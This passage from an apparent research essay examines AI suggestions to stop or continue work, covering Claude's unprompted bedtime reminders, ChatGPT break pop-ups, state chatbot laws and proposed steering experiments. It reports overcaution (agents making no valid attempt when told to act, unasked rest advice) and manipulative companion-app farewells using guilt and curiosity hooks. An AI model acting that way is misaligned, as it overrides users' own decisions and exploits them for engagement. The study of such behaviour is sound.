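Editing rules is also work, and an assistant could save the user some of it by watching what she does. But ignoring a message is ambiguous. Pu and colleagues point out that someone who ignores the panel during one demanding wait hasn't asked to see less of it. They suggest that the software propose a new rule for the user to accept or decline. That would also suit the SpotMe participant who objected when one negative comment seemed to affect the assistant's later behaviour. For the programmer, the proposal could be "You dismissed the last four messages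 after renames. Stop showing them?"

An editable rule protects the user only if the software follows it. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research in which controls that did nothing still made people feel more in control. Even a working setting can fail when a language model has to interpret it. Oh and colleagues ran nine models through simulated weeks with users who had stated how far the agent could go. The best model, Claude Opus 5, went as far as the user wanted in only 52% of cases, and the others did so in 39% to 51%. Newer models may do better, but more reasoning made little difference in the one model the researchers tried it on.

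In many of these failures, the agent was too cautious. When the user had told it to act, it made no valid attempt 77% of the time. That is annoying but easy to notice. A programmer who sets the rule "Ask before changing anything outside the tests" is at more risk from an agent that acts without asking, since the rule may lead her to stop checking the rest of her code. Ordinary software could enforce this rule by blocking any change to files outside the tests until she approves it, so she wouldn't have to depend on how the model interprets her instruction.

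## Explaining suggestions to stop or to continue

If the programmer regrets accepting "Now is a good time to review this", she can close the review and ask what prompted the message. But once she accepts "Let's stop here", she shuts her laptop and probably never asks, so the AI has to give its reason for stopping along with the suggestion. In the best-known case of an AI telling people to stop, they got either no reason or one they couldn't rely on.

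### Claude's reminders to rest

By May 2026, hundreds of Reddit users had reported that Anthropic's model Claude kept telling them to rest or go to sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes messages ranging from "get some rest" to "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Some people found this thoughtful, but others were annoyed, partly because Claude often got the time wrong. One user wrote that Claude often did this "at like 8:30 in the morning", suggesting that they pick the work up again in the morning.

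Some users guessed that Anthropic was looking after their wellbeing, and others that it was saving computing power by discouraging long sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks both explanations are unlikely, because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it and because Anthropic had just made a deal for more computing capacity. The lack of usage information doesn't rule out much, because an instruction to end long conversations would require only the length of the current one, which the model has access to.

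Outside experts offered other explanations. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from similar situations in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who co-founded an AI research lab, suggested that the cause was hidden instructions or a conversation that had nearly filled the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the habit a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. His comment implies that nobody intended the habit, but it doesn't explain what caused it.

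The cause matters to users because each guess calls for a different response.

| Suspected cause | What the user could sensibly do |
|---|---|
| Concern for the user's wellbeing | Consider whether she is tired |
| Saving computing power | Ignore the message, or complain to the company |
| A nearly full context window | Start a new conversation and carry on |
| A habit from the training data | Ignore the message |

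People could refuse a suggestion to stop by typing their next request. But without a stated reason, someone whose context window was nearly full might have gone to bed when starting a new conversation would have solved the problem. Someone who suspected cost-cutting might have ignored good advice at 2 a.m.

Claude sometimes gave reasons. A press column reposted on longform.social describes a late-night coding session that Claude tried to end, saying "it's late" and "your work will be better after some sleep". The user complained of "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" from a work tool.

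Unlike the claim about sleep, "it's late" can help people notice a badly timed message, because anyone who reads it at breakfast will see that it's wrong. The morning messages suggest that Claude was often guessing the time, but someone who reads "it's late" at midnight will naturally assume that Claude has a clock and may then count on it for a warning the next night.

### Break reminders in ChatGPT and in state law

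OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. The sample pop-up in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reads "You've been chatting a while" and asks whether this is a good time for a break. It has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*, users have to click or tap through the pop-up to continue.

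"You've been chatting a while" is a vague trigger rule. The user can check that it's true but can't predict the next reminder from it. OpenAI didn't announce how often the reminders would appear, according to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*

The buttons make refusing easy, but neither lets her ask for fewer reminders or choose what counts as a long session. She also can't report that the reminder was unhelpful, because she would click "Keep chatting" whether she found it useless or appreciated it but wanted to finish a paragraph first. OpenAI listed the reminders under the heading "Keeping you in control of your time" and promised to keep adjusting when and how they appear, but in the published sample users can't make that adjustment themselves.

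OpenAI gave no figures on whether the reminders get people to take breaks. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* was sceptical of their effect "without seeing actual data", and added that the reminders give OpenAI some protection from criticism.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to send users they know are minors a notice, at least every three hours, reminding them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as productivity or technical assistance. The programmer's assistant would probably be exempt even if the programmer were a minor.

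The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice that the user is "not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. It contains no break reminder, although people often group New York's law with California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* describe other states that have mixed the two states' approaches.

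| State | Who gets the repeated notice | How often | Does it suggest a break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Minors | Every three hours | Yes |
| Oregon | Minors | Every three hours | Yes |
| New York | Everyone | Every three hours | No |
| Washington | Everyone | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | No |

Anyone can look up a rule written into a statute, which is one advantage it has over Claude's and ChatGPT's reminders. California's law also requires the reminder "by default", which seems to allow a setting that turns it off.

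New York's governor nevertheless presented the notice as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes Bores, a New York lawmaker, as saying that people already know they are talking to an AI but start treating it like a human anyway, and that the interruption interferes with that process.

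This partly answers the objection that identity labels only repeat what people already know, which is probably why such a label had no effect in the British persuasion experiment. But if the benefit comes from the interruption, a notice about the time would interrupt just as well and would also give the user something to act on.

Teenagers' posts about quitting offer some support for that. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts about the companion app Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. The teenagers commonly stopped or cut back when they recognised that the app was harming them, returned to offline life, or when the platform became more restrictive. A message such as "You have been here for three hours" might help users recognise harm, while "this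 is not a human" seems less relevant. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "quit", so the posts reflect heavy users who had already thought about the problem.

A law signed in September 2026 repeals California's three-hour reminder requirement and replaces it with stronger measures (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators that allow children will have to turn off push notifications and lasting memory by default, among other duties, most of which apply from July 2027. The law also imposes time limits for minors (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

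A limit that ends the session is no longer a nudge, and explaining it doesn't give the decision back to the teenager. Legislators may well want to keep that decision from children.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps often push users to continue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short conversations and announced after four exchanges that it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to this goodbye used guilt, curiosity or similar pressure to try to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this.

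They then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Jessie's reply varied at random. Everyone could leave by clicking a button and confirming, or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent (average) | Time before leaving (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
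| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who read the "one more thing" reply after a 15-minute chat expected about as much enjoyment from continuing as those who got a friendly goodbye (57 and 58 out of 100), but they were much more curious (68 compared with 52). In the first experiment, anger helped to explain why people kept writing after each type of manipulative reply, apparently because some stayed to tell Jessie off. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued and found that 75.4% of the people repeated that they wanted to leave,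 and 42.8% were polite about it.

These numbers should be read with some caution because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so nobody had decided to leave for reasons of their own. Also, "one more thing" invites a reply, unlike "take care", and some of the extra messages are just people asking what the thing was. The extra time averaged under a minute and a half, though that could add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion every night.

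The most effective reply worked by withholding information, so people stayed to find out what Jessie would say. "I exist solely for you" gave a reason to stay but kept people for less than half as long. The replies also differed in tone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reason. But it suggests that putting the content in the message would be a simple remedy for the curiosity hook. If Jessie had something useful to add, such as a reminder about tomorrow's appointment, the user could read it and leave.

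Users may not demand this themselves. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The "one more thing" group scored 43 out of 100, not significantly different from the 46 for a neutral reply. The "I exist solely for you" group scored 70. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people don't notice the curiosity hook, but their participants rated it as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they seem to have noticed it and not minded much.

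The audit can't show whether the companies intended any of this. Longer sessions bring in money through advertising and subscriptions, and Flourish's clean result suggests that a company's aims matter. But a model that plays affectionate characters could have picked up clingy farewells from fiction, much as Claude may have picked up its bedtime talk. In that case, a company could truthfully say it had no such purpose, and its users would still have trouble leaving.

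Lawmakers have tended to focus on suggestions that appeal to emotion. An early draft of California's 2025 law was broader. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have required reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging more use. The final law dropped that requirement but kept the break reminder. Most of the 12 state laws surveyed in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) restrict manipulative engagement, but generally only when the user is a minor.

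New York went further in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 categories of features that companies may not offer to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. The categories include emotional appeals, flattery, and unprompted content about the user's emotions. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the sponsor's memo criticizes chatbots that simulate sadness and instil guilt to prolong use.

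In the experiments, guilt explained none of the extra engagement, although De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt may require a longer relationship than a single chat. "I exist solely for you" clearly looks like an emotional appeal, but "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people chatting longest, doesn't obviously fit any category on the list. The list may also cover some well-meant reminders. For example, "You seem overwhelmed, let's stop here" is unprompted content about the user's emotions, unlike "this chat is long".

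### What is different about stopping

An assistant that suggests a review at a bad moment wastes a little of the programmer's attention. A bad suggestion to stop can leave a bug that crashes the app, and one to continue can make her lose a night's sleep. The assistant usually has little information about either consequence.

Her judgement may also be at its worst when the suggestion appears. If she is tired, she may welcome any excuse to go home. Or she may be too absorbed in the sixth bug to notice that she has read the same line four times.

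She also can't tell whose interest the message serves from whether it suggests stopping or continuing. A company that charges a fixed monthly price saves computing costs when she stops, and one that sells advertising earns more when she stays. Even a reminder to take a break can suit a company that wants long-term customers. OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people did what they came for than about time spent, but also that it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A user who takes breaks and comes back every day does well on that measure. The reminder may still be good for her, but sending her away doesn't show that the company is giving anything up.

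### Four versions of "let's stop here"

Suppose it is 8:30 in the morning. The programmer has been in one long chat with her assistant since six, five of the six bugs remain, and she has promised a release at noon. The assistant displays one of these messages:

- "Let's stop here."
- "Let's stop here. You will work better rested."
- "Let's stop here. This chat is long, and I cannot see the time."
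- The message about the long chat, with two buttons: "Keep going" and "Don't suggest this again".

The table compares them on the four abilities that make up decision authority.

| Version | Notice | Understand | Refuse | Change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | Uncertain, as it could be a report that the work is done | No | By typing her next request | No |
| Benefit claim | More likely | Only why rest is good | By typing, against sound general advice | No |
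| Trigger rule with its limits | Yes | Yes, if the rule is real | By typing | Only by starting a new chat |
| Trigger rule and buttons | Yes | Yes, if the rule is real | One click | Yes, if the button works |

The bare message leaves her guessing, as Claude's users did. She may even think that the assistant can't go on.

She can at least tell from the benefit claim that the message is about her and not the code. But if she wants to continue, she has to disagree with a true sentence, which makes refusing slightly harder.

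The message about the long chat takes about as long to read and is far more useful to her. She can see that it has nothing to do with the bugs or with how tired she looks. "I cannot see the time" also prompts her to tell the assistant that it's morning and the release is at noon. The same words would help at midnight, when they might get her to look at the clock. Including a number, as in "this chat has passed 100 messages", would be better still because she could predict the next suggestion.

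Even without a setting, she can change the outcome by starting a new chat, which resets the length. But this is clumsy, and she would lose the assistant's record of the morning's work. With the buttons, she can dismiss the message in one click and switch it off permanently.

A company can write this message honestly only if it has found the rule that triggers the suggestion. Nobody could have confidently written "this chat is long" under Claude's bedtime messages, because nobody outside Anthropic had established what triggered them, and McAllister's post gave no cause. The second half of the message is easier to write, because the company's engineers can check whether the surrounding software gives the model the time without explaining why the model keeps mentioning sleep. If Claude had no clock in those conversations, saying so would have cleared up much of the confusion about bedtime messages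 at 8:30 in the morning.

The design of the buttons can also pressure her. If the company earns more from long sessions, it could make "Keep going" large and bright and put "Don't suggest this again" in small grey type. That second option is also rather broad, so she should have a narrower choice too, such as "Not in this chat."

She could also answer in words. In *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students spent two weeks with a coaching agent that checked in every morning and evening. They accepted some suggestions, negotiated or resisted others, and corrected the agent's assumptions. A reply like "Ask me again after the release" states a preference that a pair of buttons couldn't express. But the study's agent was sometimes rigid and moved on too early, so she would need confirmation that the assistant had recorded her answer. It could reply, "No more suggestions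 to stop until you say the release is out", provided ordinary software enforces this.

The company could also give the assistant a clock, which would be better than apologising for not having one. The assistant would still have to admit in its message that it doesn't know her deadlines.

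## Measuring whether the user kept the decision

Suppose a company wanted to know which version of "Let's stop here" leaves the programmer in control. It couldn't count how often people follow wrong advice, because it wouldn't know when stopping was the right choice. It would probably use measures that are easy to record, such as how many people accept the suggestion or how free they say they felt, but both can mislead.

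### What the usual measures miss

As with the preselected 11-minute study, an acceptance rate doesn't separate people who agreed with the suggestion from those who went along with it. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, explains why studying choices more closely doesn't solve this. If a programmer stops when the assistant suggests stopping and carries on when it suggests carrying on, we can't tell from her choices which she prefers.

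Counting the people who refuse or switch off a nudge has a related problem, which Goldin illustrates with a sandwich shop that gives every customer a free apple or orange. When the apples are in front, 80% of customers take an apple, and when the oranges are in front, 40% take an apple. Fewer people go against the display when the apples are in front (20% compared with 40%), so a count of refusals favours putting the apples there. But that count reflects only the preferences of people the display doesn't affect. The other 40% of customers take whatever is in front, and nobody knows which fruit they prefer. If three-quarters of them preferred oranges, putting the oranges in front would give 90% of all customers the fruit they wanted, compared with 70% for the apples.

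The people a nudge sways can also want different things from the people who resist it. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) found that, in one employer's pension plan, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want the pension. So if few programmers click "Don't suggest this again", the company has learned very little about what the others want.

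Asking people how much control they felt is more direct, but people can feel in control while software leads them. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) compared two ways of helping 28 people work out what they wanted from a content feed. Those whose AI spoke first reported more agency than those who had to start the conversation themselves (5.43 compared with 4.07), because they felt they were "actively exploring" instead of "passively scrolling". They may have been right, since a good prompt can help someone with a vague aim, but the rating would look the same if the AI had led them somewhere they didn't want to go. Experiments also show that a preselected option can change what many people choose without lowering their ratings of their own autonomy. Ratings are still worth collecting, because they reveal annoyance and pressure that a log of clicks wouldn't show.

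Researchers can also reveal the nudge afterwards and ask whether people want to change their choice. They did this in the book experiment, where "Sponsored" labels made no difference to the answers. People who keep their choice after learning everything about the nudge have at least had a chance to object. But they may defend a choice just because they made it, and some choices can't be reversed by then, such as a programmer's decision to go home at 5:40.

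### Tossing a coin for the suggestion

A better test would start before the suggestion appears. At the beginning of a session, the assistant would ask the programmer how many bugs she wants to fix and when she wants to finish, with "I don't mind" and "You decide" among the possible answers. Most experiments on appropriate reliance already record the decision in stages, including 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

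At a natural pause in the work, the software tosses a coin. Half the programmers see "Let's stop here" and the other half see "Let's keep going". Inertia is the same in both groups, so it should largely cancel out when researchers compare them:

steering = P(stop | told to stop) − P(stop | told to continue)

Steering is the percentage of programmers who stop among those told to stop, minus the percentage who stop among those told to continue. It is zero if the suggestion has no effect and 100 percentage points if everyone obeys.

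A second coin flip decides whether the message includes a reason. In an invented example, without a reason, 55% of users stop when told to stop and 35% stop when told to continue. Steering is the difference between the two, 20 points. With a reason, the shares are 65% and 30%, so steering is 35 points.

Goldin and Reck show how to use such a difference to estimate how many people follow the default. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If customers are assigned a default at random, and none would choose the opposite of whichever default they got, then 25% follow the default, 40% would agree either way and 35% would refuse either way. By the same reasoning, among programmers who get no reason, 35% would stop whatever the message, 45% would carry on whatever the message, and 20% would do whatever the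 assistant suggests. Adding a reason raises the share who do whatever it suggests to 35%.

Some people do the opposite of what software suggests, and each of them cancels out one follower in the steering measure. If 25% followed the suggestion and 5% defied it, steering would be 20 points, even though the assistant changed what 30% of people did.

The test also needs a group that sees no suggestion. If 50% of that group stop, then "Let's stop here" raises the share who stop by 5 points and "Let's keep going" lowers it by 15, so the second message has the larger effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) included a comparison of this kind, in which people used flip cards instead of talking to an AI. On health topics, people who talked to an AI that had not been explicitly instructed to steer them were less likely to strengthen their beliefs than people who used the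 cards, a difference that comparing two AIs would not have shown.

### True and false reasons

The rise from 20 to 35 points doesn't show that the reason did harm. Goldin and Reck assume that what the researchers vary doesn't affect what people want, which is plausible for a pre-ticked box but not for a reason. If the assistant adds "Your last three fixes each broke a test", a programmer who meant to carry on may sensibly conclude that she is too tired. Her change of mind would count as steering, even though she had used the information well.

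To test whether people use the information in the reason, a third coin flip determines whether the reason is true. Some programmers read that they broke three tests when they did, and others read it when they broke none. Suppose the suggestion steers people by 20 points on its own, 33 with a false reason and 35 with a true one. The reason then adds 13 points even when it is false and only 2 more when it is true, so it persuades people without informing them. If the false reason steered by 12 points instead, people must have been checking it. They would also have held the false statement against the suggestion, since 12 is less than the 20 points it gets with no reason.

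This test measures whether users can tell true reasons from false ones, much as d′ measures whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. It has a precedent in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), in which 1,192 people rated their belief in news headlines before and after an AI assessed them. Some people saw only a deceptive verdict, and others also saw a deceptive explanation. Deceptive AIs that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones. But headlines are true or false, and each deceptive explanation in that study defended a wrong verdict. In the stopping test, the suggestion stays the same and only the truth of the reason changes, so nobody has to decide when the programmer ought to stop.

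The false reason must be one she could catch, so it should concern her own tests and not, say, the company's servers. Researchers could first ask a separate group to check each statement, and keep only those most people judge correctly.

Testing whether it helps to disclose a trigger rule needs a different design. Because the message was chosen at random, "This message appears when all the tests pass" would be false for everybody. Researchers would have to use real rules, giving some programmers an assistant that suggests stopping when the tests pass and others one that suggests stopping when the usage allowance is low. They would then randomise which of the two rules the message states, so that half the programmers read the real one. If those programmers are no better than the rest at turning down suggestions that conflict with their plans, the disclosure isn't helping them.

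Telling people false things about their work is hard to justify unless they have agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers should reveal the false statements at the end. A practice project with planted bugs would avoid most of the harm, but people may be less careful with it than with their own code because less is at stake.

The test also needs a large sample. With 400 sessions in each of the four groups (true or false reason, stop or continue), the 2-point gap would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true reason could still steer people 10 points more than the false one. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 3,800 sessions per group.

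### What she wanted at the start

Steering shows how many people the assistant moved, but not whether it moved them away from their own plans. The answers from the beginning of the session help with that. Suppose 40% of programmers had planned to stop at about this point and 60% had planned to go on. These invented figures fit the ones above:

| Message | Planned to stop, and did | Planned to go on, and did | All who kept to their plan |
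|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's stop here" | 85% | 65% | 73% |
| "Let's keep going" | 65% | 85% | 77% |
| "Let's stop here", with a reason | 91% | 53% | 68% |
| "Let's keep going", with a reason | 55% | 87% | 74% |

On average, 75% of people keep to their plan without a reason and 71% with one. The drop looks small beside the rise in steering because a coin toss picks the message, so somebody who always obeys still follows her own plan half the time. Real assistants don't choose their suggestions at random. Far fewer people could keep to their plans if the assistant sent them home early to save its company money, and far more could if it took their plans into account. The study should therefore include a group whose assistant makes suggestions in its usual way.

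The programmer may have learned something at 5:30 that made her plan a bad one, in which case she may have lost nothing by breaking it. The researchers should therefore ask her the next day where she would have liked to stop. Hindsight may distort her answer, but if she wanted beforehand to go on and still wishes she had, the suggestion probably left her worse off.

Programmers who answered "You decide" need to be analysed separately, because they may follow every suggestion and still be doing what they chose to do. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) treats deference to AI as a problem only when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their values. Those who answered "I don't mind" have no plan to compare with the outcome, so for them the test can measure steering but not much else.

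Asking about plans may also change the result, because someone who has just typed "all six bugs" may feel committed to that plan. Comparing them with a group that is never asked would show how large this effect is. If steering is much lower among people who were asked, the question is protecting them, and the company might want to keep it in the product.

The study should run for several weeks, because people get used to messages. A new coin flip should pick the nudge's direction each session, but each programmer should stay in the same explanation group throughout. Otherwise, a false reason on Monday would affect how she reads a true one on Tuesday. Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which people see different versions of a choice can affect what they do.

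Suppose that suggestions with a true reason steer people's choices by 35 points in the first week. If by the fourth week that effect has fallen to 12 points, and the effect with a false reason has fallen to 11, people have probably stopped reading the reasons. If the effect is still 30 points with a true reason but has fallen to 5 with a false one, people have learned to check the reasons. The analysis must keep counting people who switch the suggestions off, because otherwise the later weeks would cover only those who never minded them.

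### Existing instruments

Researchers have built several tools for judging AI's influence on people, including two benchmarks and a large study of real conversations. None of them tests an assistant that suggests stopping without being asked.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) has no answer key, so it borrows a standard from deliberative polls. Organisers of these polls record the views of a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefings, discuss policies in small groups and question experts. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Most discussed a topic from earlier polls, which together covered 65 policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

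Views on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, while the views of people who talked about travel showed no such pattern. But the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a 0-to-10 scale, and the conversations didn't. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. They also caution that an AI can move opinion in the same direction as a poll by quite different means.

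Their results give another reason to distrust ratings. The six models had similar effects on people's views, but people liked some of them much more than others. For instance, people rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most questions about whether its replies were accurate, compelling and enjoyable.

No deliberative poll covers whether to fix one bug or six, but researchers could imitate one by having some programmers spend ten minutes with a colleague going through the open bugs, the deadline and how tired they are before deciding whether to stop. If people using the assistant stopped at very different points from this group, something other than the facts would probably be influencing them. Because this test would compare only averages, it could miss an assistant that persuaded the right number of people to stop, but the wrong people.

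*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests the assistant without users. GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 short requests, 500 for each of six behaviours that support human agency. Twenty-five models replied to the requests, and OpenAI's o3 marked the replies against a list of faults.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
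| Deferring important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. The requests that tested this came from users with unusual priorities, such as liking palindromes, and models lost marks for steering them towards conventional benefits like money. Similarly, an assistant might respond to a programmer who wants to fix all six bugs by mentioning rest.

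The benchmark's closest match to a suggestion about stopping is deferring important decisions, but there the user asks the model to make a decision such as whether to leave a job. Every test is a single exchange, so it can't include an assistant that interrupts someone in the second hour of a session. Sturgeon and colleagues want future work to cover longer interactions. A seventh behaviour would be fairly easy to add. A simulated user would name a stopping point, and the model would lose marks if it later urged her to stop before that point or carry on past it without mentioning what she said. This would show what assistants tend to suggest but not how people respond, since no real person makes a choice in the benchmark.

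*Who's in Charge?* used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that real users had on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, during one week of December 2025. It assessed each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. Severe potential was rare, and the most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development.

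This study includes procedural suggestions but has no separate category for them. Its example of mild potential for distorted action is a user asking, "Should I send this now?" In one severe pattern, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages to copy, and Claude supplied both the messages and timing instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours." In both cases, the user had asked for direction. The programmer's session would probably not have reached the main classifier, because an earlier filter removed purely technical work.

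Users also tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when people had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, such as writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Training an assistant on immediate approval could therefore reward conversations that people later regret.

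Sharma and colleagues found signs of such regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018% of conversations. They regard their estimates of actual harm as probable lower bounds, because people often don't come back to tell the AI. The undercount would be especially bad for suggestions to stop, because the transcript ends when the user agrees. If a programmer then lies awake thinking about the five bugs, the transcript won't show it.
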